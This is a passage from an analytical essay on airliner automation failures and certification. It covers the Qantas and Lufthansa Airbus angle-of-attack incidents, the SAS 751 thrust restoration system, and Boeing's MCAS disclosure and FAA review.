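The gap resulted from an earlier fix. Airbus had started with the A320's algorithm, but on a test flight in December 1991 sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected the accurate sensor 1. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm and added the holding period. It chose 1.2 seconds as the longest time the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring.

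The safety assessment listed the failure condition that later occurred, a false high reading causing a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract. Airbus graded it hazardous but set itself a stricter target than that grade required, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. It concluded that the condition could arise only if two units gave wrong data at once. The unit's manufacturer had not identified the spiking fault in its analysis, and Airbus had never seen more than a few spikes on one flight. EASA told the ATSB that an authority would not usually look closely at a design change of this kind.

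The design met the limit for a failure graded hazardous, which is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. One such event in 28 million flight hours is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, though this is well above Airbus's own target. After the accident, EASA and Airbus discussed the grade and kept it at hazardous. The ATSB agreed because it thought a worse outcome very unlikely.

Airbus gave crews a procedure for the fault and later redesigned the algorithm, and the unit's manufacturer improved its self-tests. Before crews had this procedure, the same unit had failed in the same way in September 2006, without affecting the flight path, and that crew took 30 minutes to switch off its air data. When a unit on another Qantas A330 began spiking in December 2008, the crew had the procedure and switched off the air data in 28 seconds. They needed to know only which signs to look for and which switch to use, not how the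 algorithm worked.

### Lufthansa 1829

A frozen sensor is harder to catch than a spiking one because its reading stays believable. Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321, took off from Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. According to the German investigators' interim report (BFU, 2015), angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 stuck at about 4.5 degrees within ten minutes of takeoff and stayed there for an hour and a half. Sensor 3 kept working, but the aircraft's computers used only sensors 1 and 2 in their calculations as long as both seemed valid.

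High angle-of-attack protection activates above a threshold that falls as Mach number rises. While the aircraft was slow, the threshold was above the frozen value of 4.5 degrees, so the frozen value did no harm. As the aircraft accelerated, the commander noticed the protection band on the speed display rising unusually fast. By the time the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot at 08:03:52, the threshold had fallen to 4.2 degrees, and the protection immediately activated and lowered the nose.

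The function was designed to keep lowering the nose until the measured angle of attack fell to the threshold. The sensors were frozen, so the measured angle could not fall however far the nose dropped. The descent also increased the Mach number, which lowered the threshold further. The co-pilot pulled the sidestick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds the commander took over, pulled fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, some 4,000 feet lower than before.

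Pulling back on the stick worked because it lets the pilot demand a larger angle of attack, up to a second limit. That limit was 5.8 degrees when the autopilot disconnected, but it falls as Mach number rises. If it had dropped below the frozen reading of 4.5 degrees, even full back stick would not have been enough. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015) warns of this worst case, in which the crew cannot stop the nose from dropping.

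About a minute after the descent began, the computers rejected air data unit 3, the only one with a correct angle of attack, because its reading differed from the other two. The computers compared each reading with the mean of all three. If the frozen sensors read 4.5 degrees and the working one read 1.5, the mean would be 3.5, so the working sensor would be 2 degrees from the mean and each frozen sensor only 1 degree from it.

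The commander now had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. The autopilot would not engage, and the crew found no suitable procedure in their handbook. In text messages with the airline's technicians, they mentioned a fault message about sensor 3. The technicians suggested switching off unit 3 if necessary. The crew tried this at 08:36, but it changed nothing because the computers were already ignoring that unit. At 08:52 the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen, and five minutes later that switching off unit 2 might be enough.

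The crew did so at 08:59. With units 2 and 3 both unavailable, the computers switched from *normal law*, which has all the envelope protections, to *alternate law*, which has fewer. High angle-of-attack protection stopped, the commander could release the stick, and the autopilot worked again. The aircraft landed safely 50 minutes later.

The ATSB reports that Airbus had foreseen that two air data units might be wrong at the same time, first for the A320 family, which includes the A321, and again for the A330 and A340. For the later aircraft, Airbus calculated a probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour, using failure analyses from the units' manufacturers. Such analyses are a poor guide to the risk from ice, which can stop two sensors outside the fuselage from working even when the electronics work properly.

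Angle-of-attack sensors had frozen or jammed on earlier flights. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an A320 that crashed near Perpignan in 2008 after water entered sensors 1 and 2 during rinsing three days earlier and froze in flight. In 2012, all the angle-of-attack sensors on an A330 jammed during a climb, and the protection activated. EASA's *EAD 2012-0264-E* (2012) named the sensors' conical mounting plates as a suspected cause. The authorities ordered flat plates, and Airbus wrote an emergency procedure for blocked sensors, which EASA's *AD 2014-0103* (2014) mentions. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2014) treated the procedure as unnecessary once the flat plates were installed. The deadline for removing the conical plates from the A320 family passed in July 2013, but the A321's sensors froze sixteen months later. The flat plates addressed one cause of jamming,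 and the computers were still vulnerable to any other.

This time EASA required both an emergency procedure and replacement sensors, neither of which changed the voting logic. From 11 December 2014, airlines had to add the procedure to the flight manual before the next flight and inform all crews. The procedure was to switch off two of the three air data units, which disables the protection. The 2015 directive required airlines to replace any captain's or first officer's sensor of the type on the Lufthansa aircraft with one designed to behave better in heavy rain. Airlines had seven months to replace the sensors on the A318 and A321 and 22 months on the A319 and A320.

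### Voting, filtering and common causes

Voting works when most of the sensors are right, and engineers usually justify it by assuming that sensors fail independently. Suppose each of two sensors gives a dangerous false reading once in 100,000 flight hours. If they fail together only by coincidence, the rate is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, well within the limit for a catastrophic condition. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects both, such as ice, the rate is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times higher and far outside the limit. A third sensor of the same type may not help much, since the same cause can affect it too, as it did on the A330 in 2012.

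The service record suggests that sensors fail together more often from a common cause than by coincidence. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 5,000 aircraft would average one event in about 67 years. Yet two or more angle-of-attack sensors jammed at the same time on Airbus aircraft at least three times between 2008 and 2014. Airbus's calculation covered only false data that pushes the nose down, but two of the three cases did activate the protection.

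With only two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which reading is right. Detecting the disagreement might still have saved the Turkish aircraft, because the autothrottle could have disconnected and alerted the crew. Instead, the autothrottle relied on the left altimeter to detect its own errors. MCAS read one sensor at a time, so it also made no comparison until Boeing's redesign added one.

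Protecting against one kind of fault can expose the aircraft to another. Taking the median of the three angle-of-attack readings would have stopped the Qantas spikes, since the median of 50.6, 2.3 and a third reading near 2.3 is about 2.3. Airbus gave up the median for angle of attack because it was worried about two neighbouring sensors being wrong together. The A320 family's algorithm had no holding period, so spikes like those on the Qantas flight would not have affected it significantly, but it did not protect against two frozen sensors.

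A filter that ignores live data must eventually start using it again, and the Qantas algorithm failed when it did so. The ATSB wants engineers to test how safety-critical functions respond to different inputs in every mode, especially during transitions between modes. It thought that range checks, rate limits on each sensor, or a comparison between angle of attack and pitch could have prevented the Qantas drops or made them milder. It also noted that extra checks add complexity and can introduce new errors, so designers need a reason to include them. Airbus saw no reason to add them because it believed the algorithm could already handle any fault in a single unit.

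### The case for envelope protection

Envelope protection also prevents accidents. In July 2012 an Air France A321 lost speed on its approach to Paris without its crew noticing. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) records that the protection activated and that the aircraft was undamaged. The Turkish crew also failed to notice their speed falling on approach, but their 737 had no comparable protection, and it stalled. Although the two flights differed in other ways, the protection was designed for this kind of unnoticed speed loss.

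Statistical evidence is less direct, because prevented accidents leave few records. Airbus told the ATSB that the A320, A330 and A340 have a lower accident rate than earlier, simpler generations. This is consistent with Airbus's figures on loss of control, but it does not isolate the effect of envelope protection. The ATSB, which has no stake in the comparison, found no significant evidence that software-based flight controls had generally fallen short of appropriate safety levels.

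False activation has done little harm by comparison. The Qantas fault injured 119 people and killed nobody in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. If the protection prevented even one fatal stall in that time, it saved more lives than the fault took. Frozen sensors make the balance less certain because EASA considered that they could lead to loss of control, although nobody was injured on the Lufthansa flight.

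Airbus had also limited what the A330's protection could do near the ground. Below 500 feet it acts only after the high reading has lasted two seconds, by which time the computers would have rejected a single faulty unit. In simulations of a false activation just above that height, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the crew did nothing. A false reading from two frozen sensors could last longer than two seconds, but the threshold is higher at low speed, so a reading frozen during the climb is less likely to exceed it.

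These are good reasons to give a protection authority over the controls, but not to hide its inputs. Showing pilots the three angle-of-attack readings would not weaken the protection, although it would give them more to watch. The Lufthansa aircraft had automatically sent all three readings to the technicians at 08:11, seven minutes after the descent began. Another 41 minutes passed before anyone told the crew that two of the sensors might be frozen.

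## What manufacturers tell pilots and airlines

The Lufthansa crew knew that their aircraft had high angle-of-attack protection and lacked only the sensor readings that had triggered it. Other crews have encountered functions they had never heard of, because the manufacturer did not describe them to pilots or the airline did not pass the description on. In 1991, Scandinavian Airlines System (SAS) had not passed on to its pilots the description of an automatic system that kept raising the power of two damaged engines until both failed.

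### SAS flight 751

On 27 December 1991 a McDonnell Douglas MD-81 took off from Stockholm with clear ice on its wings. The ice broke off at liftoff and went into the engines, which are at the tail, behind the wings. According to the Swedish Board of Accident Investigation's *Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (1993), the damaged fan blades disturbed the airflow and the engines began to surge. In a surge, the air in the compressor reverses direction with a bang. Reducing power enough normally stops a surge, and adding power makes it worse. Both engines failed within 80 seconds, and the crew glided the aircraft into a field, where it broke into three pieces. All 129 people on board survived.

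The system that added power later became known as Automatic Thrust Restoration (ATR). Some airlines cut thrust soon after takeoff to reduce noise on the ground, which leaves less thrust available if an engine then fails. When the FAA approved this practice, it expressed views that led to a system to restore the thrust automatically. The FAA certified it in March 1983, and McDonnell Douglas fitted it as standard, even for airlines such as SAS that did not use the noise procedure.

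ATR armed itself when three conditions were met:

1. The flight director, which shows pilots the pitch and bank to fly, was in its takeoff setting.
2. The aircraft was more than 350 feet above the ground.
3. Both engines were below the thrust used for abandoning a landing, called go-around thrust.

ATR then compared the engines. If their pressure ratios, a measure of thrust, differed by 0.25 or more and their fan speeds differed by at least 7 percentage points in the same direction, ATR treated this as an engine failure. It released the throttles from their fixed takeoff position and commanded the autothrottle to advance them towards go-around thrust. The autothrottle always moved both levers together, so the engine that had triggered ATR also got more power. Advancing the lever of a dead engine does no harm, but this engine was still running and surging.

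At the first surge, the pressure ratios differed by 0.286 (1.943 and 1.657) and the fan speeds by 19.4 points, which was enough to activate ATR.

| Time after the nose came up | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 seconds | Right engine surges for the first time |
| 26 seconds | ATR switches the autothrottle to go-around thrust |
| 35 seconds | Both throttles begin to advance |
| 43 seconds | Captain pulls the right throttle back slightly |
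| 64 seconds | Left engine surges for the first time |
| 76 seconds | Right engine fails |
| 78 seconds | Left engine fails |

The captain moved the right throttle back by about 10 per cent of its travel. ATR had already moved it forward by about 7 per cent, so it ended up only 3 per cent below its takeoff position. When he let go, it began to advance again. The thrust target rose with altitude, and the left engine's throttle had gone from under 70 per cent of full travel to 89 per cent by the time that engine surged. The investigators could not establish whether the captain's reduction would have stopped the surging without ATR, but they thought the left engine would probably not have surged if its thrust had stayed at the takeoff setting.

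### Where knowledge of ATR stopped

McDonnell Douglas did not give ATR its own indicator light. Its activation showed only through indications that served other purposes. The autothrottle's mode changed from "CLMP" to "EPR G/A", one button on the thrust panel went out and another lit up, and the throttle levers moved. A related system on the same aircraft, which added fuel after an engine failure, did have its own light. A pilot who knew about ATR could have recognised the mode change, but the crew were also dealing with heavy vibration and rapidly changing engine readings.

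Nobody at SAS knew about ATR, although the airline had manuals that described it. The FAA-approved flight manual described it under a heading about thrust reductions for noise, a procedure SAS did not fly, and the manufacturer's crew operating manual did so under a heading about selecting the takeoff mode. Neither manual used the name ATR until 1992. SAS pilots worked from the airline's own adaptation of the crew operating manual, which omitted the description. McDonnell Douglas had also left ATR out of the manual its own pilots used for test flights before delivery.

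The Swedish Board of Accident Investigation put most of the responsibility for this gap on the airline. It held that every operator must know these manuals, and that careful study would have led SAS to notice the system and train its pilots on it. It also criticised the approval of ATR, because the FAA had not foreseen that a surge could activate the system and increase power to the surging engine. The Board blamed the accident on SAS's inadequate procedures for finding and removing ice. It found that the pilots' lack of training in handling surges and the activation of ATR without their knowledge also contributed.

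The NTSB, which followed the investigation because the aircraft was American-built, disputed this in a letter that the Board appended to its report. The NTSB's representative saw no support for the finding that the pilots lacked the knowledge to identify the fault. The first officer had said "compressor stall" within seconds, and two SAS pilots travelling as passengers had recognised the surging from the cabin. The representative argued that pulling back the throttle is the well-known response, and that the crew's failure to do this contributed to the accident. The representative also rejected the finding that nobody at SAS knew about ATR, because SAS had the documents and should have known. Having the documents may make SAS responsible for the ignorance, but it does not show that anyone there had read and understood the passages.

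The NTSB argued more convincingly that the crew could have disabled ATR without knowing about it. The first step of the checklist for engine surging was to switch off the autothrottle, and ATR could not move the levers without it. But pilots did not have to know this checklist by heart, and SAS had not practised it in the simulator. When the investigators tried it there, reaching the first step took about as long as the engines had lasted. SAS had also told its pilots not to rush after an engine malfunction, following a 1989 crash at Kegworth, England, in which the crew had shut down the wrong engine.

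In April 1992 the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, adding a warning that an engine surge could activate ATR and instructions for handling a surge during takeoff, beginning with disconnecting the autothrottle. The Swedish investigators wanted pilots to memorise and practise the first steps, and airlines to be able to deactivate ATR. A pilot who had memorised those steps would have been protected even without having heard of ATR.

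### How MCAS left the manual

ATR had written the description, but the airline missed it. Boeing described MCAS in an early draft of the 737 MAX crew operating manual, then removed the description before any airline could read it. The version that airlines received contained only the abbreviation, in a list at the front.

Boeing's stated reason was that pilots would have no use for the information. In March 2016 its chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to agree to remove MCAS from the manual and the training, arguing that it was imperceptible to crews and operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA officials who set training requirements agreed, knowing only of the earlier, high-speed version. The argument had some merit for that version, but much less for the low-speed one that Boeing was then introducing. It also covered only correct operation, not activation by a faulty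 sensor.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep differences from the previous model few and small. The FAA grades the training that pilots need when they move between versions of an aircraft. Boeing wanted the MAX to need no more than Level B, which pilots can complete with computer lessons, without a simulator. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes Level B as a design objective for the aircraft. Simulator time is expensive, and pilots do not carry passengers while they train. Boeing had agreed to charge Southwest Airlines, the largest customer, $1 million less per aircraft if the MAX needed simulator training.

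This aim affected how Boeing talked about MCAS from early on. At a June 2013 meeting, Boeing staff noted that presenting it as a new function could mean more certification work and more training. They proposed describing it externally as an addition to the existing speed trim system and using the name MCAS only internally. Committee staff call this a plan to downplay MCAS, and also report that Boeing rejected an indicator light for it.

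The description was true. MCAS was part of the speed trim system, and when the FAA later compared the two models, it found no difference in handling that pilots would notice, whether MCAS was working or switched off. But the comparison leaves out unwanted activation, the one condition in which Boeing's safety assessment relied on the pilot. Someone who considered only the conditions it covers could honestly conclude that pilots had nothing to learn.

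### What pilots learned after Lion Air 610

Lion Air 610 crashed on 29 October 2018. Eight days later Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings. It warned that the stabilizer could move nose-down in increments and told crews to use the runaway stabilizer procedure. On 7 November the FAA made the instruction mandatory in an emergency directive. Neither document named MCAS or explained that the movements came from a function designed to make them.

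Boeing first described MCAS to all MAX operators in a message on 10 November, twelve days after the crash. The American Airlines pilots' union relayed the message to its members, and several unions protested that nobody had told their pilots about a system that could move the stabilizer. When union representatives met Boeing later that month, a Boeing executive replied that the company tried not to overload crews with unnecessary information, so they would remember what was important.

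The bulletin and the directive gave pilots a list of signs, such as a stick shaker on one side only, and an action to take. In the short term that was arguably more useful than a description of the software. But they did not explain why the movement would return after each correction, or that extending the flaps or engaging the autopilot would stop it. When the captain of Lion Air 610 extended the flaps, knowing this would have given the crew a reason to leave them down.

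### The alert that did not work

Boeing's documents described the "AOA DISAGREE" message as a standard feature of the MAX, but a software error had disabled it on many of the aircraft. Pilots flying those aircraft could take the absence of the message as a sign that their angle-of-attack sensors agreed.

Boeing engineers discovered the error in August 2017, a few months after the first deliveries. The company reviewed it, concluded that the missing message did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in a display software update due in 2020. It did not tell airlines or the FAA until after the Lion Air crash. Boeing argued that the message was supplementary information and that no procedure required pilots to know the angle of attack to fly the aircraft.

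According to the FAA, the message appears when the two sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The difference was well above 10 degrees on both accident aircraft, so a working message would have appeared early in both flights. It might not have changed what the pilots did, because its checklist dealt with errors in airspeed and altitude and would not have led them to the stabilizer.

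The stronger argument for the message is that it could have helped mechanics after the flight before Lion Air 610. If that crew had reported that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, the report would have pointed the engineers in Jakarta to the faulty part. The Indonesian investigators listed the missing message among their contributing factors for this reason. Boeing had considered only how pilots would use the message in flight, but mechanics depend on pilots' written reports of what they saw.

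The updated software shows the message on every MAX. It also keeps the message on the screen through landing so that a busy crew does not miss it, whereas the earlier software could blank it below 400 feet.

### The load reduction device

The MAX's engines contain another protective device that many pilots knew little about. If a bird strike breaks a fan blade, the unbalanced fan can shake the engine hard enough to damage the structure around it. The CFM International LEAP-1B engine therefore has a *load reduction device*, which separates the fan rotor from the rest of the engine. EASA's *Potential Risk Management Issue after Engine Load Reduction Device Activation* (2025) explains that this mechanical part is designed to give way at a set load and that the crew does not control it.

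When the device operates, it can release oil into the engine, which supplies air to the cockpit and cabin. That is a reason to include the device in the manual, even though pilots do nothing to make it work and have nothing to undo afterward. In 2023, bird strikes triggered the device on two Southwest Airlines flights, one leaving Havana in March and the other leaving New Orleans in December, and both had smoke on board.

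On the New Orleans flight, Southwest 554, the smoke filled the cockpit. Mexico Business News' *NTSB Calls for LEAP-1B Fixes; Boeing Plans Update by 1Q26* reports that the first officer had trouble seeing the captain clearly. He then pulled the fire switch for the damaged engine. According to AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Warns of Smoke Risk on Boeing 737 MAX*, this closed the valve that lets air from that engine into the aircraft, and the smoke quickly cleared. EASA records no injuries on either flight.

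The LEAP-1B received its certificate in 2016, but Boeing did not explain the device in its manuals until 2024, after both events. Aviation Week's *NTSB Urges Swift Action, More Awareness On CFM Leap Safety System* reports that the NTSB was still concerned that MAX pilots might not understand the device or what could happen after it activates.

The NTSB issued five recommendations on 18 June 2025 in *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines*. It marked one urgent, asking the FAA to make sure airlines tell their crews about the New Orleans event and Boeing's changes to the manual and checklists. In two others, it asked Boeing and CFM to finish software that would close the air valve automatically, and in a fourth it asked the FAA and EASA to require that software. The fifth was for the authorities to check two related engines, used on some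 Airbus A320neo-family aircraft and on the Chinese C919. EASA knew of no activation in service on the A320neo family.

It makes sense to tell crews first, because that can happen within weeks, while new engine software has to be certified. The NTSB acknowledged that pilots can limit the smoke themselves, but expected the software to close the valve faster and reduce their workload. Pilots will need the information less once the valve closes automatically, but they will still have to recognise the smoke if the valve fails to close.

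The FAA agreed with the recommendations and told FlightGlobal that it had alerted operators to the possibility of smoke. Shepardson's *US safety board wants warnings on Boeing 737 MAX engines* reports that Southwest said it had already notified its crews and had procedures in place. The software took longer, with Boeing's target at the time of the recommendations being the first quarter of 2026. Broderick's *Boeing and CFM Are Closing In On Leap Safety Fix* later reported that CFM was close to completing the work and that the FAA planned to mandate it.

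### How much pilots need to know

An airliner has far more automatic functions than any pilot could remember, and each page on a function that never needs attention distracts from pages on functions that do. Boeing's worry about overloading crews was therefore reasonable in principle. Knowing about a function can even mislead pilots if they spend time working out which system is responsible instead of stopping the movement. This is why pilots learn to respond to symptoms. The crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the night before the accident saved it this way without having heard of MCAS.

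Disclosure is also not enough to prevent an accident. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed after Boeing and the FAA had issued their warnings, and SAS already had a description of ATR before its own accident. If manufacturers add text after every accident, important passages become harder to find. The description of ATR was already easy to miss because of the heading it appeared under.

A manufacturer cannot justify withholding information about a function on the grounds that pilots need to do nothing about it if it also relies on them to protect the aircraft when the function fails. Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS relied on pilots in this way, to stop unwanted activation. Boeing argued that the runaway stabilizer procedure already gave pilots what they needed. That argument depends on whether pilots would recognise the intermittent movements of MCAS from a procedure that described continuous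 ones.

The current rules leave this opening, because an applicant can rely on a general procedure without naming the function. A workable test for disclosure would look at the function's possible effects on the pilot's task, and could consist of two questions:

1. Could the function's operation, malfunction or loss require the crew to do something, or to avoid doing something?
2. Could the function move a control against what the pilot has just done, or move it again after the pilot has corrected it?

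If the answer to either is yes, the manufacturer should tell pilots that the function exists, when it acts, how to recognise it, and how to stop it or deal with its effects. If both answers are no, the description can stay in the engineering and maintenance manuals.

| Function | Crew action needed? | Can it work against the pilot? | What pilots would have to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATR | Yes, if an engine surges | Yes | It can advance both throttles; disconnect the autothrottle |
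| MCAS, original version | Yes, if it acts on a false reading | Yes | It acts with flaps up and autopilot off, and repeats; trim fully, then use the cutout switches |
| Load reduction device | Yes, if smoke enters | No | Smoke may follow severe fan damage; shut off air from that engine |
| Start-up self-test of the trim monitor in the revised MAX software | No, unless a light comes on | No | What the light means |

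The second question is needed because the first depends on engineers foreseeing what can go wrong. Nobody had foreseen that a surge would activate ATR, so engineers who assessed it honestly in 1983 might have found no crew action to disclose. But anyone who knew how ATR worked could see that it would push a throttle forward again after a pilot had pulled it back.

The test also limits how much pilots have to learn. The Qantas crew that had the procedure for a spiking data unit needed to know only the signs of the fault and which switch to use, and a few lines would have been enough for MCAS. Manufacturers could still evade the test by assuming that pilots will recognise any malfunction without help, so someone would have to check the answers with pilots who do not know which malfunction to expect. The test would also produce more text than the present rules do, although much of it could go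 into existing checklists, where pilots look when something is wrong.

### Manuals and training for the MAX's return

Before the MAX could fly passengers again, the FAA required Boeing to redesign MCAS and to revise or add eight procedures in the flight manual.

| Checklist | What changed |
|---|---|
| Runaway Stabilizer | Covers movement that is continuous or inappropriate for the flight conditions; adds memorised steps for controlling pitch and speed and for using electric trim |
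| Stabilizer Trim Inoperative | Gives more emphasis to trimming by hand, and notes that slowing down makes it easier |
| Speed Trim Fail | States that the speed trim system will not work for the rest of the flight |
| Airspeed Unreliable | Lets crews identify a reliable airspeed without looking up tables of pitch and power |
| AOA Disagree | Sends crews straight to Airspeed Unreliable |
| Altitude Disagree | Sends crews to Airspeed Unreliable if the airspeeds disagree too |
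| Airspeed Disagree | Unchanged, but now part of the flight manual |
| Stabilizer Out of Trim | Tells crews not to take off if the light is on |

The new condition for a runaway stabilizer is a tacit admission that the old one did not fit MCAS well. The changes also put three disagreement messages in one checklist, so a crew that sees several at once no longer has to choose where to start.

Boeing and the FAA also considered adding an instruction for silencing a false stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker. Some foreign authorities favoured it to reduce distraction. FAA crews tried it in 42 simulator runs. To reach the breaker, they had to loosen their belts or harnesses or turn too much attention away from flying, and one pilot had to leave his seat. In one case, a crew pulled the wrong breaker, which silenced the shaker but caused other faults that were hard to notice. The FAA left the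 step out of its procedure because it judged the step riskier than the noise. This supports restraint in manuals, since even an accurate instruction can make a pilot's situation worse.

The FAA changed its mind about training. In March 2019 its Flight Standardization Board, the panel that sets minimum training for each aircraft type, tested an early version of the revised software. The board's pilots flew stalls, upset recoveries and escape manoeuvres with MCAS working and with MCAS failed, and found no difference in handling between the MAX and the older 737. The board provisionally concluded that ground lessons would be enough. The FAA's list of scenarios for those tests does not include MCAS activating when it should not.

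Boeing recommended simulator training in January 2020. That September, pilots from airlines and from the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities evaluated a new training programme near London's Gatwick Airport, and the authorities agreed that every MAX pilot needed both ground and simulator sessions. The ground training, which can be computer-based, covers what MCAS does and when it acts, how to trim by hand, how speed affects the force needed on the trim wheel, and how to recognise the effects of a failed angle-of-attack sensor.

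In the simulator, pilots experience MCAS working correctly as the aircraft approaches a stall. They handle a runaway stabilizer and practise each of Boeing's techniques for trimming by hand, including one that takes both pilots. They also fly a takeoff in which one sensor gives a false high reading and the airspeed becomes unreliable, as in both accidents. The FAA required US airline pilots to complete the programme before flying the MAX, and advised other countries to treat it as a minimum.

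## What the certifying authority knows

When the FAA's training evaluators agreed in 2016 to leave MCAS out of the manual, they had an outdated idea of what it did, as did any FAA engineer who relied on the certification documents. A function can be hidden from the authority as well as from the pilots, even when some of the authority's staff have heard of it. This removes an important safeguard, because the authority cannot challenge a safety assessment's assumptions about a function it does not understand.

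### Who reviewed the approval

The FAA chartered the Joint Authorities Technical Review in June 2019 under Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB. None of the FAA staff among its 28 members had worked on certifying the MAX. The team met for four weeks in all and spent two weeks reviewing Boeing's compliance documents, but it could not see some information because of export controls and accident investigation rules. The findings are the whole team's, but the recommendations come from individual members and did not need general agreement.

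The US Secretary of Transportation appointed a special committee of five experts to review the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) aircraft certification process. They relied on briefings and interviews with the FAA, Boeing, unions and trade associations. Their task was to improve the process and "not find fault", and they did not evaluate the aircraft or Boeing's assumptions. By contrast, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure set out to establish who had failed. Over 18 months, they received about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews.

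The technical review is the best guide to what the FAA could have learned from the documents, because its members read them. The Special Committee is more useful for understanding how the process is meant to work. The House staff had the most evidence about conduct inside Boeing and the FAA, but they wrote for one party's members.

### Unchanged parts of an old design

A new aircraft has to meet the latest version of every design regulation. Under section 21.101, the *changed product rule*, a new model of an existing aircraft has to meet the latest versions only in the areas that the manufacturer changes or that those changes affect. Even there, the manufacturer can meet an older version instead if the change is not significant, or if meeting the latest one would be impractical or add little to safety. The MAX had exceptions to about 40 regulations.

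The angle-of-attack sensors fell outside this review. Boeing had carried them over from the 737 NG, and adding MCAS did not change how they worked. But with MCAS, a false reading could move the stabilizer. The rule covers the areas that a change affects and leaves out those, such as the sensors, that can affect the change. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted the FAA to include both, and to presume that a change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew, until the applicant shows otherwise.

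The FAA's guidance on when a design needs a completely new certificate focuses on large structural changes. It does not count new software or a new role for the crew as a substantial change, and it does not clearly define terms such as "substantial" and "affect". FAA officials told the panel different things about how to apply the rule. The panel nevertheless found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that FAA staff never doubted that the MAX qualified as a new model of the 737.

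Boeing's application listed 12 significant changes, including new engines, a longer nose landing gear and a reshaped tail cone. MCAS came under the eleventh, "system revisions".

The Special Committee asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether a new certificate would have brought closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft, and the experts consistently said no. It also noted that repeated amendment is normal. Airbus's certificate for the A320 family has 43 amendments, compared with 13 for the 737.

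This answer is only partly convincing. Many of the people interviewed worked for organisations that depend on amended certificates. The committee said a new certificate would have meant certifying the unchanged parts again, which would have included the angle-of-attack sensors. The aircraft would also have had to meet the whole alerting rule, unless the FAA granted exemptions. But the committee was right that a new certificate would not have guaranteed a safer design, because Boeing could still have relied on the pilot to stop the stabilizer. The committee wanted the FAA to examine more closely how a changed part works with the rest of the aircraft and how successive changes add up.

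The House committee's staff considered the two crashes of a compliant aircraft clear evidence of a "fundamentally flawed" regulatory system. The crashes exposed a serious gap in the rules, but they are weaker evidence about the system as a whole, which had a good safety record. Members of the technical review were less sure than the staff that the MAX met every requirement. They could not work out, for example, how Boeing had met the current rule on autopilots, since the MAX autopilot does not disconnect when the stick shaker starts.

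### A description spread across many documents

The certification programme had 93 detailed plans, and Boeing submitted many of its documents as revisions of 737 NG documents, which left the description of MCAS fragmented. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA technical staff could not have learned key details from these documents, such as which signals MCAS used and how far it could move the stabilizer. The panel expected someone to have assessed the complete function, including the unchanged parts it relied on, although it would not have expected a separate safety assessment for a single flight control function.

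The functional hazard assessment did not give the FAA the information it lacked. The FAA received only a summary, around the time it authorised its own test flights, which was too late to influence the design. The details, including important assumptions, were in Boeing's internal coordination sheets.

Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but separate groups had each received only part of the information. The panel believed that if the technical staff had known the details, they would probably have required an *issue paper*, a document in which the applicant and the FAA settle how an unusual feature will meet the rules. MCAS was unusual because it moved the stabilizer to change how the control column felt, rather than to trim the aircraft. An issue paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator.

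Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker based on the 767 already had a version of it. The panel thought the two versions differed enough that Boeing should have drawn the FAA's attention to the MAX version.

Classifying MCAS differently could also have changed the outcome. MCAS lowered the nose near a stall, and the panel could not rule out that MCAS and related functions together amounted to a stall protection system. Under FAA guidance, a single failure must not be able to trigger such a system. Boeing had presented MCAS as an addition to speed trim, so nobody held it to that standard.

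The fragmentation extended into Boeing, where, according to the House committee's staff, the chief project engineer for the MAX approved MCAS without fully understanding it. The Special Committee took a generally favourable view but also found that communications had sometimes been fragmented. No one presented an assessment of the aircraft's overall operational risk, which was not required.

### Design changes that the documents missed

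Boeing's safety analysis covered only the high-speed version of MCAS, specified in Revision C of the software requirements. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the certification plans and some of the documents submitted to the FAA, including the preliminary safety assessment, also did not describe the extension to low speeds. Even an FAA engineer who had pieced the description together would therefore have learned about a function with a quarter of the authority it had in service.

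There was time to correct the documents. Boeing had reached Revision D by early 2016, and according to the Special Committee's timeline, the FAA accepted the detailed certification plans in November 2016 and issued the certificate in March 2017. But the process had no step that would send a late design change back through the earlier analyses. Similarly, when MCAS was removed from the manual, at about the time of Revision D, no formal process required specialists in certification, operations, maintenance and human factors to agree to the removal.

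The FAA could also learn about the function from flight tests. The Special Committee stresses that Boeing and the FAA covered MCAS in their certification flights, with the system working and with it inoperative. Testing those two conditions does not show what happens when MCAS acts on a false reading. The FAA's rules did not require tests that combined an equipment failure with a human failure, so its test pilots could fly the aircraft without encountering the sequence that later caused the accidents.

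### Delegation to the manufacturer's staff

The FAA lets Boeing's own employees make many of the findings needed for certification, under an *Organization Designation Authorization*. Individual Boeing employees had similar powers for the 707 in the 1950s, and the Canadian and European authorities also use forms of delegation. The Special Committee argues that delegation keeps the FAA from falling behind the industry's expertise and lets it concentrate its staff on the matters most critical to safety. Company staff may not approve exemptions or unproven technology. But this limit works only if someone recognises that a function is new, and Boeing's engineers had not recognised that MCAS was.

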